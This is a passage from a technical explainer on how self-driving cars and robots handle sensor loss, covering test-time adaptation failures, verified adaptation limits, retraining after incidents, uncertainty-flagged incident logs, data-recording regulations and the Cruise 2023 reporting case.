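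Freezing the gain at its last value might not have saved the aircraft, because Adams was falling from thin air into thick, and a gain that suited the top of the flight would have been too strong lower down. A safer fallback would have used fixed gains that engineers had checked for each height and speed. On the first two X-15s, the pilot selected the gains, although NASA rated the adaptive system superior for flights out of the atmosphere. A car that enters degraded mode should likewise load parameters verified for that mode instead of keeping the last ones.

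### Networks that adapt to bad images

Neural networks can also change during use, through test-time adaptation. The system has no correct answers to learn from while it runs, so it needs a substitute. One common method, Tent, adjusts a few parameters to make the network's outputs more confident. Confidence is a poor guide when the images are bad, because a network can become more confident without becoming more accurate.

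In *Agent-Wise Test-Time Normalization for Camera-Based Cooperative Perception with Corrupted Collaborators*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on vehicles that share what their cameras detect. They added heavy artificial fog to the neighbouring vehicles' images and left the main vehicle's images clear. The scores below measure detection accuracy from 0 to 100.

| Setting | Score |
|---|---|
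| Clear images everywhere | 56.81 |
| Fog on the neighbours, frozen network | 37.25 |
| Main vehicle alone, ignoring its neighbours | 38.31 |
| Fog, Tent-style learning in the whole image-processing network | 1.59 |
| Fog, Tent-style learning only in the neighbours' copy | 3.94 |

The network had already lost about a third of its accuracy, and learning left it detecting almost nothing. The update rewarded certainty, so it pushed the scores of many weak detections towards zero until none remained. With a different threshold, it pushed the scores towards one, and the network reported about 12,000 objects per frame. Restricting learning to the neighbours' copy of the network didn't protect the main vehicle, because it still combined their results with its own.

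A milder method only recalculates the averages that the network uses to scale its signals. When Wang and colleagues pooled those averages across all vehicles, the main vehicle's detection score fell from 38.31 to between 31.63 and 34.73, although its cameras were clear. They then kept the main vehicle's original averages and calculated each neighbour's separately from its current images. This raised the scores in fog from 29–37 to 43–59 across four versions of the system. Because the averages come only from current images, errors can't accumulate. However, rescaling can't restore images missing from blocked cameras.

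The collapse is strong evidence against that update, but Wang and colleagues used one random seed and didn't try resets or selecting which images to learn from. Such choices can affect accuracy. In *The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026), an image classifier using Tent recognised 1.48% of foggy images correctly, while one using EATA, which filters the images it learns from, recognised 45.55%.

Other results favour adaptation. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (Guha Majumdar and Saha, 2026) tests three adaptation methods on small photographs with 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths. Tent raised average accuracy by 13.29 percentage points, and at the greatest strength it raised accuracy from 56.49% to 81.42%. None of the methods collapsed over a continuous run of 256 batches.

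Each method still did worse than the frozen network in 6 or 7 of the 75 conditions. These were mostly mild cases, such as slight fog or a small change in brightness, where the frozen network was already at least 90% accurate. The test used batches of 200 varied images of single objects, whereas a car's consecutive frames are nearly identical and a stuck camera keeps repeating the same frame. The good average result is therefore weak evidence for adapting during sensor loss.

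### Faults that a fixed controller can't survive

Some faults leave no safe alternative to adapting. An aircraft that loses part of a wing can't stop, and engineers can't verify a manoeuvre for every possible shape of damage. The aircraft's old control gains may make it unstable, so freezing them could guarantee a crash that trying new responses might prevent.

NASA's experience supports this argument. In X-15 simulations, engineers changed the aircraft's stability until pilots couldn't fly it without help, and the MH-96 adaptive controller still gave acceptable handling. In flight, it coped with a distorted tail surface taken from another aircraft and with a coating that thickened one side of the tail by an inch. The simulations overstate the benefit of adaptation itself because they compared the MH-96 with no assistance rather than with a good fixed controller. NASA later tested adaptive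 control on a full-scale F-18, and test pilot James Less says it could improve safety when an aircraft has structural damage or failed control surfaces.

In *RoboAda* (2026), a robot's learned policy succeeded in 95.0% of attempts with a healthy body but only 33.0% after changes such as weakened joints, halved motor response or a heavy load. Adding a layer that adapted to the altered body raised the success rate to 69.6% without changing the policy's weights, and did not hurt performance when the body was healthy.

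*Self-Adaptive VLA for Robust Robot Deployment* (2026) describes a robot that uses records of its failed attempts to adjust the next one. In one example, it missed its grasp completely, then compensated for the error in its left arm on the next try. A failed first attempt may be acceptable for a robot arm, but it often isn't for a car.

These successes involve changes to the machine's body, which alter f, the equation of motion, and adapting the controller is the right response to them. A sensor fault instead alters h, the measurement equation, so adapting makes the controller fit a false measurement. The error signal alone can't always distinguish the two. If a car's measured speed is 0.2 m/s too low, the motor may be weak or the sensor may be bad.

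Adapting to a damaged body also requires working sensors. In *Test-Time Adaptation of Manipulation Policies Under Actuator Degradation* (2026), robots with degraded motors succeeded in 32.3% of attempts when the software received three kinds of telemetry, and in 18.6% when the most useful kind was withheld. When a collision damages both the body and the sensors, the machine has the least information for adapting just when it most needs to adapt.

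### Adapting within verified limits

A designer can allow some adaptation by verifying a range of parameters instead of a single value. Suppose the steering rule may leave between 40% and 60% of the tracking error after each step, and each step adds up to 0.1 m of new error. The error then settles within 0.1/(1 − 0.6) = 0.25 m at worst, which fits the 0.35 m of room at the roadworks. This bound holds even if the fraction changes at every step, so the learning algorithm may set it anywhere in the range, while separate software enforces the limits. In more complicated systems, frequent parameter changes can cause instability, as switching between controllers can, so the proof must cover them too.

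The learning can also stay outside the main controller. *When Black-Box Robot Policies Fail* (2026) describes software that identifies a faulty sensor on a four-legged robot and repairs its readings before they reach the policy, without changing the policy's weights. In tests with injected faults, including stuck and drifting readings, the robot walked successfully in 382 of 640 runs, up from 259. The figure was 451 when the faulty sensor was correctly identified every time, so better diagnosis would help further. The researchers chose some fault cases according to how well an early version performed, which may have inflated the result.

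*Source-Learned Reliance for Selective Test-Time Adaptation of Multimodal Time Series* (2026) proposes controlling how far each sensor takes part and updating only a small subset of parameters. Another safeguard is to detect collapse and reset. *The Batch Size Can Be One* uses a stored bank of K items, which the current network periodically classifies again:

σ = (largest number of items assigned to one class)/K

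If the network starts to put nearly everything in the same class, σ approaches 1 and the software resets the network. This catches a general collapse but could miss a network that had lost only the ability to recognize cyclists.

The iLet insulin pump, a regulated product, learns each user's needs during use. Its 3-unit limit on sensor-based corrections works like the bound on θ, limiting how much a learning error can change the dose. A dose limit is easier to justify than a limit on a car's steering gain because doctors know roughly what 3 units do. The effect of a steering gain depends on speed, grip and latency.

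### Restarting learning after the incident

The car can return to normal driving long before it resumes learning, because driving with frozen parameters has little downside. A simple correction such as θ can resume updating from its saved value once the speed sensor has passed its checks on the road. Changes to network weights should wait until people have examined the data.

The first step is to set the incident data aside in a store that no training program reads automatically. The data has to include the period before the alarm, because the fault started earlier. A few seconds may be enough if the sensor failed suddenly, but if it drifted gradually, reviewers need data going back to the last check it passed.

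The reviewers then compare the suspect readings with other records. While the speed sensor was stuck, the car covered 390 m in 30 s, but the recorded speed of 9.8 m/s accounts for only 294 m. The 96 m difference reveals the fault and lets the reviewers reconstruct the true speed. They label the 300 readings as faulty instead of deleting them, because real examples of a stuck sensor are useful for testing the monitor. A model trained on the unlabeled readings would learn that a car doing 16 m/s is doing 9.8 m/s, and would underestimate its stopping distance by more than half.

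The fallback controller's actions also need labels that give the reason for them. It braked early and did not change lanes because it had little information. A policy trained to imitate those actions without the labels could learn to stop in traffic on a clear day.

Engineers retrain a copy of the model on separate computers, so a training mistake can't affect a moving car. More data from the damaged machine may not be enough. *Self-Adaptive VLA* reports that a robot policy fine-tuned on data from altered hardware still underperformed on most tasks, and that giving the policy its failed attempts as input worked better. For sensor loss, engineers can also extend modality dropout, which removes some sensor inputs during training, to include frozen inputs. This gives them far more examples than real incidents do.

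The retrained model then has to pass the old tests as well as a replay of the incident. An average score isn't enough, since accuracy fell in some conditions despite Guha Majumdar and Saha's 13-point average gain. Testing each condition separately creates false alarms, however. If each of 75 tests has a 5% chance of wrongly failing an equally good model, about four will fail by chance, so engineers should repeat the failed tests on new recordings before rejecting the model.

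Sending new weights to a whole fleet at once could turn one retraining mistake into a fault that every car shares. The operator can start with a few cars, compare them with the rest, and keep the previous version on board so a car can revert without a data link.

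## Recording what the system did not know

Reviewers can set faulty data aside only if the record shows which values to doubt. A driverless car's record may also be the best evidence of what happened. SAE International's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021), a recommended format for such records, warns that the driving system "could be the only witness" of a collision. The controller needs a value in every cycle, so when a sensor fails, the software often repeats its last good reading or calculates a substitute. An ordinary log stores that value in the same column and to the same number of decimal places as a measurement, so a reviewer may mistake it for one.

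### One stop in two logs

In this invented incident, the example car is travelling at 15 m/s when it loses most of its sight and computing power at 0.0 s. A pedestrian is standing on the pavement 60 m ahead, and the car can now see only 25 m. The monitor detects the loss and hands over to the fallback by 0.6 s, the brakes act at 1.5 s, and the car stops 9.4 m short of her. An ordinary log might contain these rows:

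| Time | Speed | Distance to pedestrian | Pedestrian's place | Command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 15.0 m/s | 60.0 m | Pavement | Hold speed |
| 0.6 s | 15.0 m/s | 51.0 m | Pavement | Brake |
| 1.5 s | 15.0 m/s | 37.5 m | Pavement | Brake |
| 2.5 s | 11.0 m/s | 24.5 m | Lane | Brake |

A reviewer would probably conclude that the car watched the pedestrian throughout, that she stepped into the road after 1.5 s, and that the car had wisely begun to brake before she moved. None of this is supported. The same rows with uncertainty flags look different:

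| Time | Distance to pedestrian | Pedestrian's place | Reason for command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 60.0 m, measured, ±0.2 m | Pavement, measured | Normal driving |
| 0.6 s | 51.0 m, estimated, ±1.9 m | Pavement, held for 0.6 s | Sight below limit |
| 1.5 s | 37.5 m, estimated, ±3.3 m | Pavement, held for 1.5 s | Sight below limit |
| 2.5 s | 24.5 m, measured, ±0.5 m | Lane, measured | Sight below limit |

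The car didn't detect the pedestrian between 0.0 and 2.5 s. It calculated its distance to her from its own movement and repeated "pavement" from its last view of her. The error bound combines the car's 1.0 m position error with the distance she could have walked at 1.5 m/s. She could have stepped off the pavement at any point in those 2.5 s, and the car braked because its sensing range had shortened, not in response to her. The log can't show when she moved, but its flags let a reviewer see that they need another source, such as a shop's security camera.

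The software can flag data as doubtful only after the monitor detects a fault. The monitor needed 0.3 s to detect the loss, so the software would have marked the entries at 0.1 s and 0.2 s as measured. Once the monitor raises the alarm, the software should add a correction marking everything since the last good reading as doubtful. It shouldn't overwrite the earlier entries, because they show what the controller was using at the time. If the monitor never detects a frozen camera, the software will keep marking its images as measured. Storing each image's own counter and time stamp lets a reviewer find the freeze later.

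### The fields of a useful record

The table shows what the example car might record when it switches to the fallback.

| Field | Entry at 0.6 s | Mistake it helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Time on a common clock | 14:07:31.6 | Putting events in the wrong order |
| Operating mode | Degraded, fallback in control | Judging the fallback as if it were the main controller |
| Sensors lost | Forward cameras and lidar, range 25 m | Assuming a full view |
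| Status of each value | Measured, estimated, held or missing | Treating an assumption as an observation |
| Age and error bound | 0.6 s, ±1.9 m | Trusting an old value as if it were new |
| Permitted actions | Straight stop only | Blaming the car for not using the shoulder |
| Pattern chosen | Straight stop, version for 0.9 s latency | Checking the stop against the wrong proof |
| Trigger for the switch | Sight of 25 m, 42 m needed | Crediting the car with reacting to the pedestrian |
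| Software version | 7.3.1 | Testing the wrong program afterwards |
| Learning | Frozen at 0.6 s | Assuming the controller's parameters were still changing |

The log needs a separate symbol for missing values. If the software writes zero when it can't count the people at a crossing, a reviewer can't tell whether the crossing was empty or the count was unavailable.

A car's computers each keep their own time, so a log can show events in the wrong order. If the braking computer's clock runs 0.5 s behind the monitor's, a brake command sent 0.3 s after an alarm appears to come 0.2 s before it. The reviewer might then look for a braking fault that never existed. The computers should synchronise their clocks regularly, and the log should include the largest offset between them.

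The flight recorder on Air France Flight 447 stored the airspeeds shown on the left-hand and standby displays but not those shown on the right-hand display. The copilot who was flying sat on the right, so investigators couldn't establish exactly what speeds he saw.

### Recording with little capacity

The car's record matters most when the car has the least computing power to spare. In the reduced schedule from the earlier example, 16 ms of each 100 ms cycle is free. A flagged record of 1 kB per cycle is easy to store, since 30 s of driving takes only 300 kB. Images take far more space. If four cameras each produce a 200 kB compressed image ten times a second, the same 30 s takes 240 MB. If the slowed processor needs 5 ms to compress each image, four images take 20 ms, which is more than the free time. Storing two images per cycle takes 10 ms, which fits.

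The recorder should run at the lowest priority so it can't delay the brakes. The control software copies its record into memory and continues, and the recorder moves it to permanent storage when the processor is free. Designers can reserve part of that storage for incidents. In normal driving, new data overwrite the oldest there, and an alarm protects the last 30 s from being overwritten.

The order of writing determines what survives if the car loses power a moment later:

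1. The switch record, with its trigger, mode and lost sensors
2. The flagged values and commands from just before the alarm, and then from each new cycle
3. A few images from the failed sensor, which may be the only evidence of why it failed
4. Images and detailed object lists from the other sensors

The software drops items from the bottom of this list first. It should also record how much it dropped, because a reviewer could mistake a gap for a second camera failure. If the power fails, a small capacitor can run the recorder long enough to finish the entry it is writing. Each entry ends with a checksum, a number calculated from its contents, so a reviewer can recognise an incomplete entry.

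A checksum doesn't stop someone from changing an entry and calculating a new one. A hash chain makes this harder. The software applies a function H that gives a practically unique number for any input, and it includes the previous result each time:

hₖ = H(hₖ₋₁, rₖ)

Here rₖ is the new entry. Changing one entry changes every later h. A manufacturer holding the whole log could still recalculate the chain, so the car should send the latest h, typically 32 bytes, to an independent organisation whenever it has a data link. Any later edit to the entries up to that point would then produce a mismatch with the h that was sent. The chain can't show that an entry was true when the car wrote it.

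### What the rules require

Current rules would capture little of the example car's stop. Two of the six below apply only after a crash, two don't cover driverless cars, and California's rule would count the stop only if someone had to move the car.

| Rule | What starts a record or report | What it captures about a loss | Would it cover the example stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 160, event data recorders | A crash | Failure state of certain sensors and systems | No |
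| UN Regulation 157, automated lane keeping | Listed events, including severe failures | The event, its time and, where appropriate, its reason | No, it applies to cars with a driver on board |
| New UN regulation on driverless systems | Listed events and collisions | Fallback responses and sensor information | Probably, once in force |
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | Events relevant to risk | Mostly left to the provider | No, cars fall under separate vehicle law |
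| US federal crash reporting | A crash | A form and a written account | No |
| California's 2026 rules | Collisions, some failures, immobilised cars, hard braking | A cause category, or sensor data after a collision | Only if someone had to move the car |

None of these rules clearly requires a system to record its error bounds or confidence. Regulation 160 comes closest. If a sensor or system that supplies a listed value has failed, the text on EUR-Lex requires that "this failure state shall be recorded". This keeps a sensor failure from appearing in the record as only a blank or a zero, but it doesn't cover a working camera in fog or a value the software has estimated.

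United Nations records show that Regulation 157 has been in force since January 2021. It requires a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD), which logs events such as activation, requests for the driver to take over and minimum risk manoeuvres. The log must identify the software version, survive a severe impact and resist tampering. Its time stamps need to be accurate only to within 1 s, during which the example car travels 15 m. That is accurate enough for the log's original purpose, which was largely to show whether the person or the system was driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN's vehicle automation group agreed in 2022 that the data could also help to settle liability, but that this wasn't the primary goal.

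The regulation that the UN forum adopted in June 2026 goes further. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* summarises the guidance behind its data annex, which calls for time-stamped records of fallbacks and departures from permitted driving conditions, and for a series of vehicle and sensor data around a collision. In April, the drafting group also proposed mandatory images from 7 s before to 7 s after a trigger, which would take up 112 MB with the four cameras above. Because the images would be mandatory, a manufacturer couldn't drop them first when the processor slows down. A February proposal from the European Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK concerned "detected objects" and the precision of recorded values, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD* (2026). However, a distance stored to the nearest centimetre can still be 3 m wrong, so precise records aren't necessarily accurate.

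Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The article lists required log fields only for certain biometric identification systems. The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as managing road traffic, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Cars are covered by vehicle approval law instead, although the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules on automated driving.

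In the United States, NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report certain crashes in which an automated system was engaged, but not safe stops after sensor loss. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations*, which covers testing, requires the same crash reports and will continue to do so if the federal order is withdrawn. It also requires cars to store sensor data from at least the 30 s before a collision in a read-only format, and companies to preserve the data for three years.

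The testing rules also replace California's old disengagement reports, in which companies counted every time the automated system switched off. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that those reports included routine and precautionary takeovers and gave little insight into safety. Companies now report a "malfunction or degradation" that prevents the system from driving reliably, but only if a test driver took over because of it. Each monthly report gives the time, place and cause, such as a hardware issue, weather or loss of communication. The change excludes many uninformative takeovers, but it also excludes those in which the driver only suspected that the car's sensors had failed.

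For commercial service, California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.8 Regulations* requires the failure reports only when a person ready to drive took over, so a driverless car that stops itself doesn't produce one. Makers of privately owned cars also don't have to give the date, time or place, and without those nobody can check a reported weather failure against weather records.

One part of the testing rules requires the company to report what kind of object the system perceived when a car brakes hard on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph (56 km/h) or more. The options include "no recognized object". Hard braking means a deceleration above 5 m/s² for at least half a second, so the example car's stop at 4 m/s² wouldn't count.

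### What Cruise left out

A complete record doesn't help regulators if the company leaves the important part out of its reports. After the October 2023 crash in San Francisco, Cruise's written reports to NHTSA described the impact but not how the car then dragged the pedestrian. Cruise had video of the dragging, which staff tried to show officials in meetings the next day, but they didn't describe the dragging in words. According to the law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, connection problems probably prevented some officials from seeing all of the video clearly.

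The financial penalties that followed were small for a company owned by General Motors:

| Authority | Date | Penalty | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | $112,500 | Withholding information about the crash |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million | Incomplete crash reports |
| US Department of Justice | November 2024 | $500,000 | Submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation |

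Losing its California permits did Cruise far more damage. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended them three weeks after the crash, partly because it found that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Such misrepresentation is still a ground for immediate suspension under the 2026 rules.

Cruise said in its November 2023 recall notice that the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, which led the car to pull over. Without an uncertainty flag, a reviewer reading only the log could have accepted that classification as fact. An entry such as "space under car: not observed" just before the car moved might have made Cruise's failure to report the dragging harder to defend, though it would not have forced the company to report it.

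### Reconstructing the cause

A reviewer can use the flags to work out what information the car had at each moment. The reviewer first puts the entries in order on the common clock and removes every value the car did not measure. Outside evidence, such as tyre marks or other people's videos, then shows what the car missed.

In the example, the car travelled 50.6 m from the moment of the loss to its final position. An undamaged car that started braking at the same place would have needed 32.6 m. Half of the extra 18 m came from the 0.6 s the system took to detect the loss and switch, and the other half came from the slower response that followed. A faster monitor and a faster fallback computer would therefore each have saved up to 9 m. Engineers can't calculate this split from the ordinary log, which doesn't record when the loss happened.

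Engineers can also replay the recorded inputs through the same software if they have the exact version and any learned parameters the car was using. If the program produces the same command again, they can change one thing at a time, such as the range of the cameras, and see whether the outcome changes. In its July letter to Tesla, NHTSA asks for such details about each crash, including the software and firmware versions, whether two named updates were installed, and whether one of them would have improved the car's detection and response. It also asks for the time between the last visibility alert and the crash, and for a recreation of what the driver's screen displayed.

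If the recorder saved the substitute values but not the raw sensor data, a replay feeds the same assumptions back into the program and appears to confirm them.

### When recorded confidence misleads

Many perception networks attach a confidence score to each object they detect, but the score is a reliable uncertainty flag only if it is calibrated. A calibrated score matches how often the network is right, so about 90 of every 100 objects recorded at 90% confidence are really there. A developer can test this by grouping recorded detections by score and checking what share of each group were real objects.

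Average calibration can hide the cases that matter after sensor loss. Suppose objects recorded at 90% confidence are correct 90% of the time in clear weather but only 60% of the time in fog, and that 5% of the detections happen in fog. Overall, 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 60% = 88.5% are correct, which looks well calibrated. An investigator who relied on that figure for a crash in fog would greatly overestimate the detection's reliability. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues found that confidence estimates consistently got worse as image corruption became more severe, even for networks that were well calibrated on ordinary images.

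Recorded error bounds need the same check. If a car records 95% bounds, about one position in 20 should fall outside them. Suppose reviewers compare 20 recorded positions with accurate ones from a street survey and find six outside the bounds. If the errors were independent, correct bounds would produce six or more such misses in only about one in 3,000 incidents, so the recorded bounds would almost certainly be too narrow. But positions from consecutive cycles share errors, so reviewers should choose moments far apart or combine several incidents.

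Objects that the network never detected have no confidence score, so a car can miss a lorry and still produce a log full of 95% detections. The record therefore needs to include the area the sensors could see, as well as the objects detected there.

Developers should store the network's raw score with the software version and the sensing conditions, and convert it into a probability later. If the car stores only the converted score and the conversion turns out to be wrong for fog, engineers may not be able to recover the original. With the raw score, they can recalculate the probability once they have enough labelled examples from fog.
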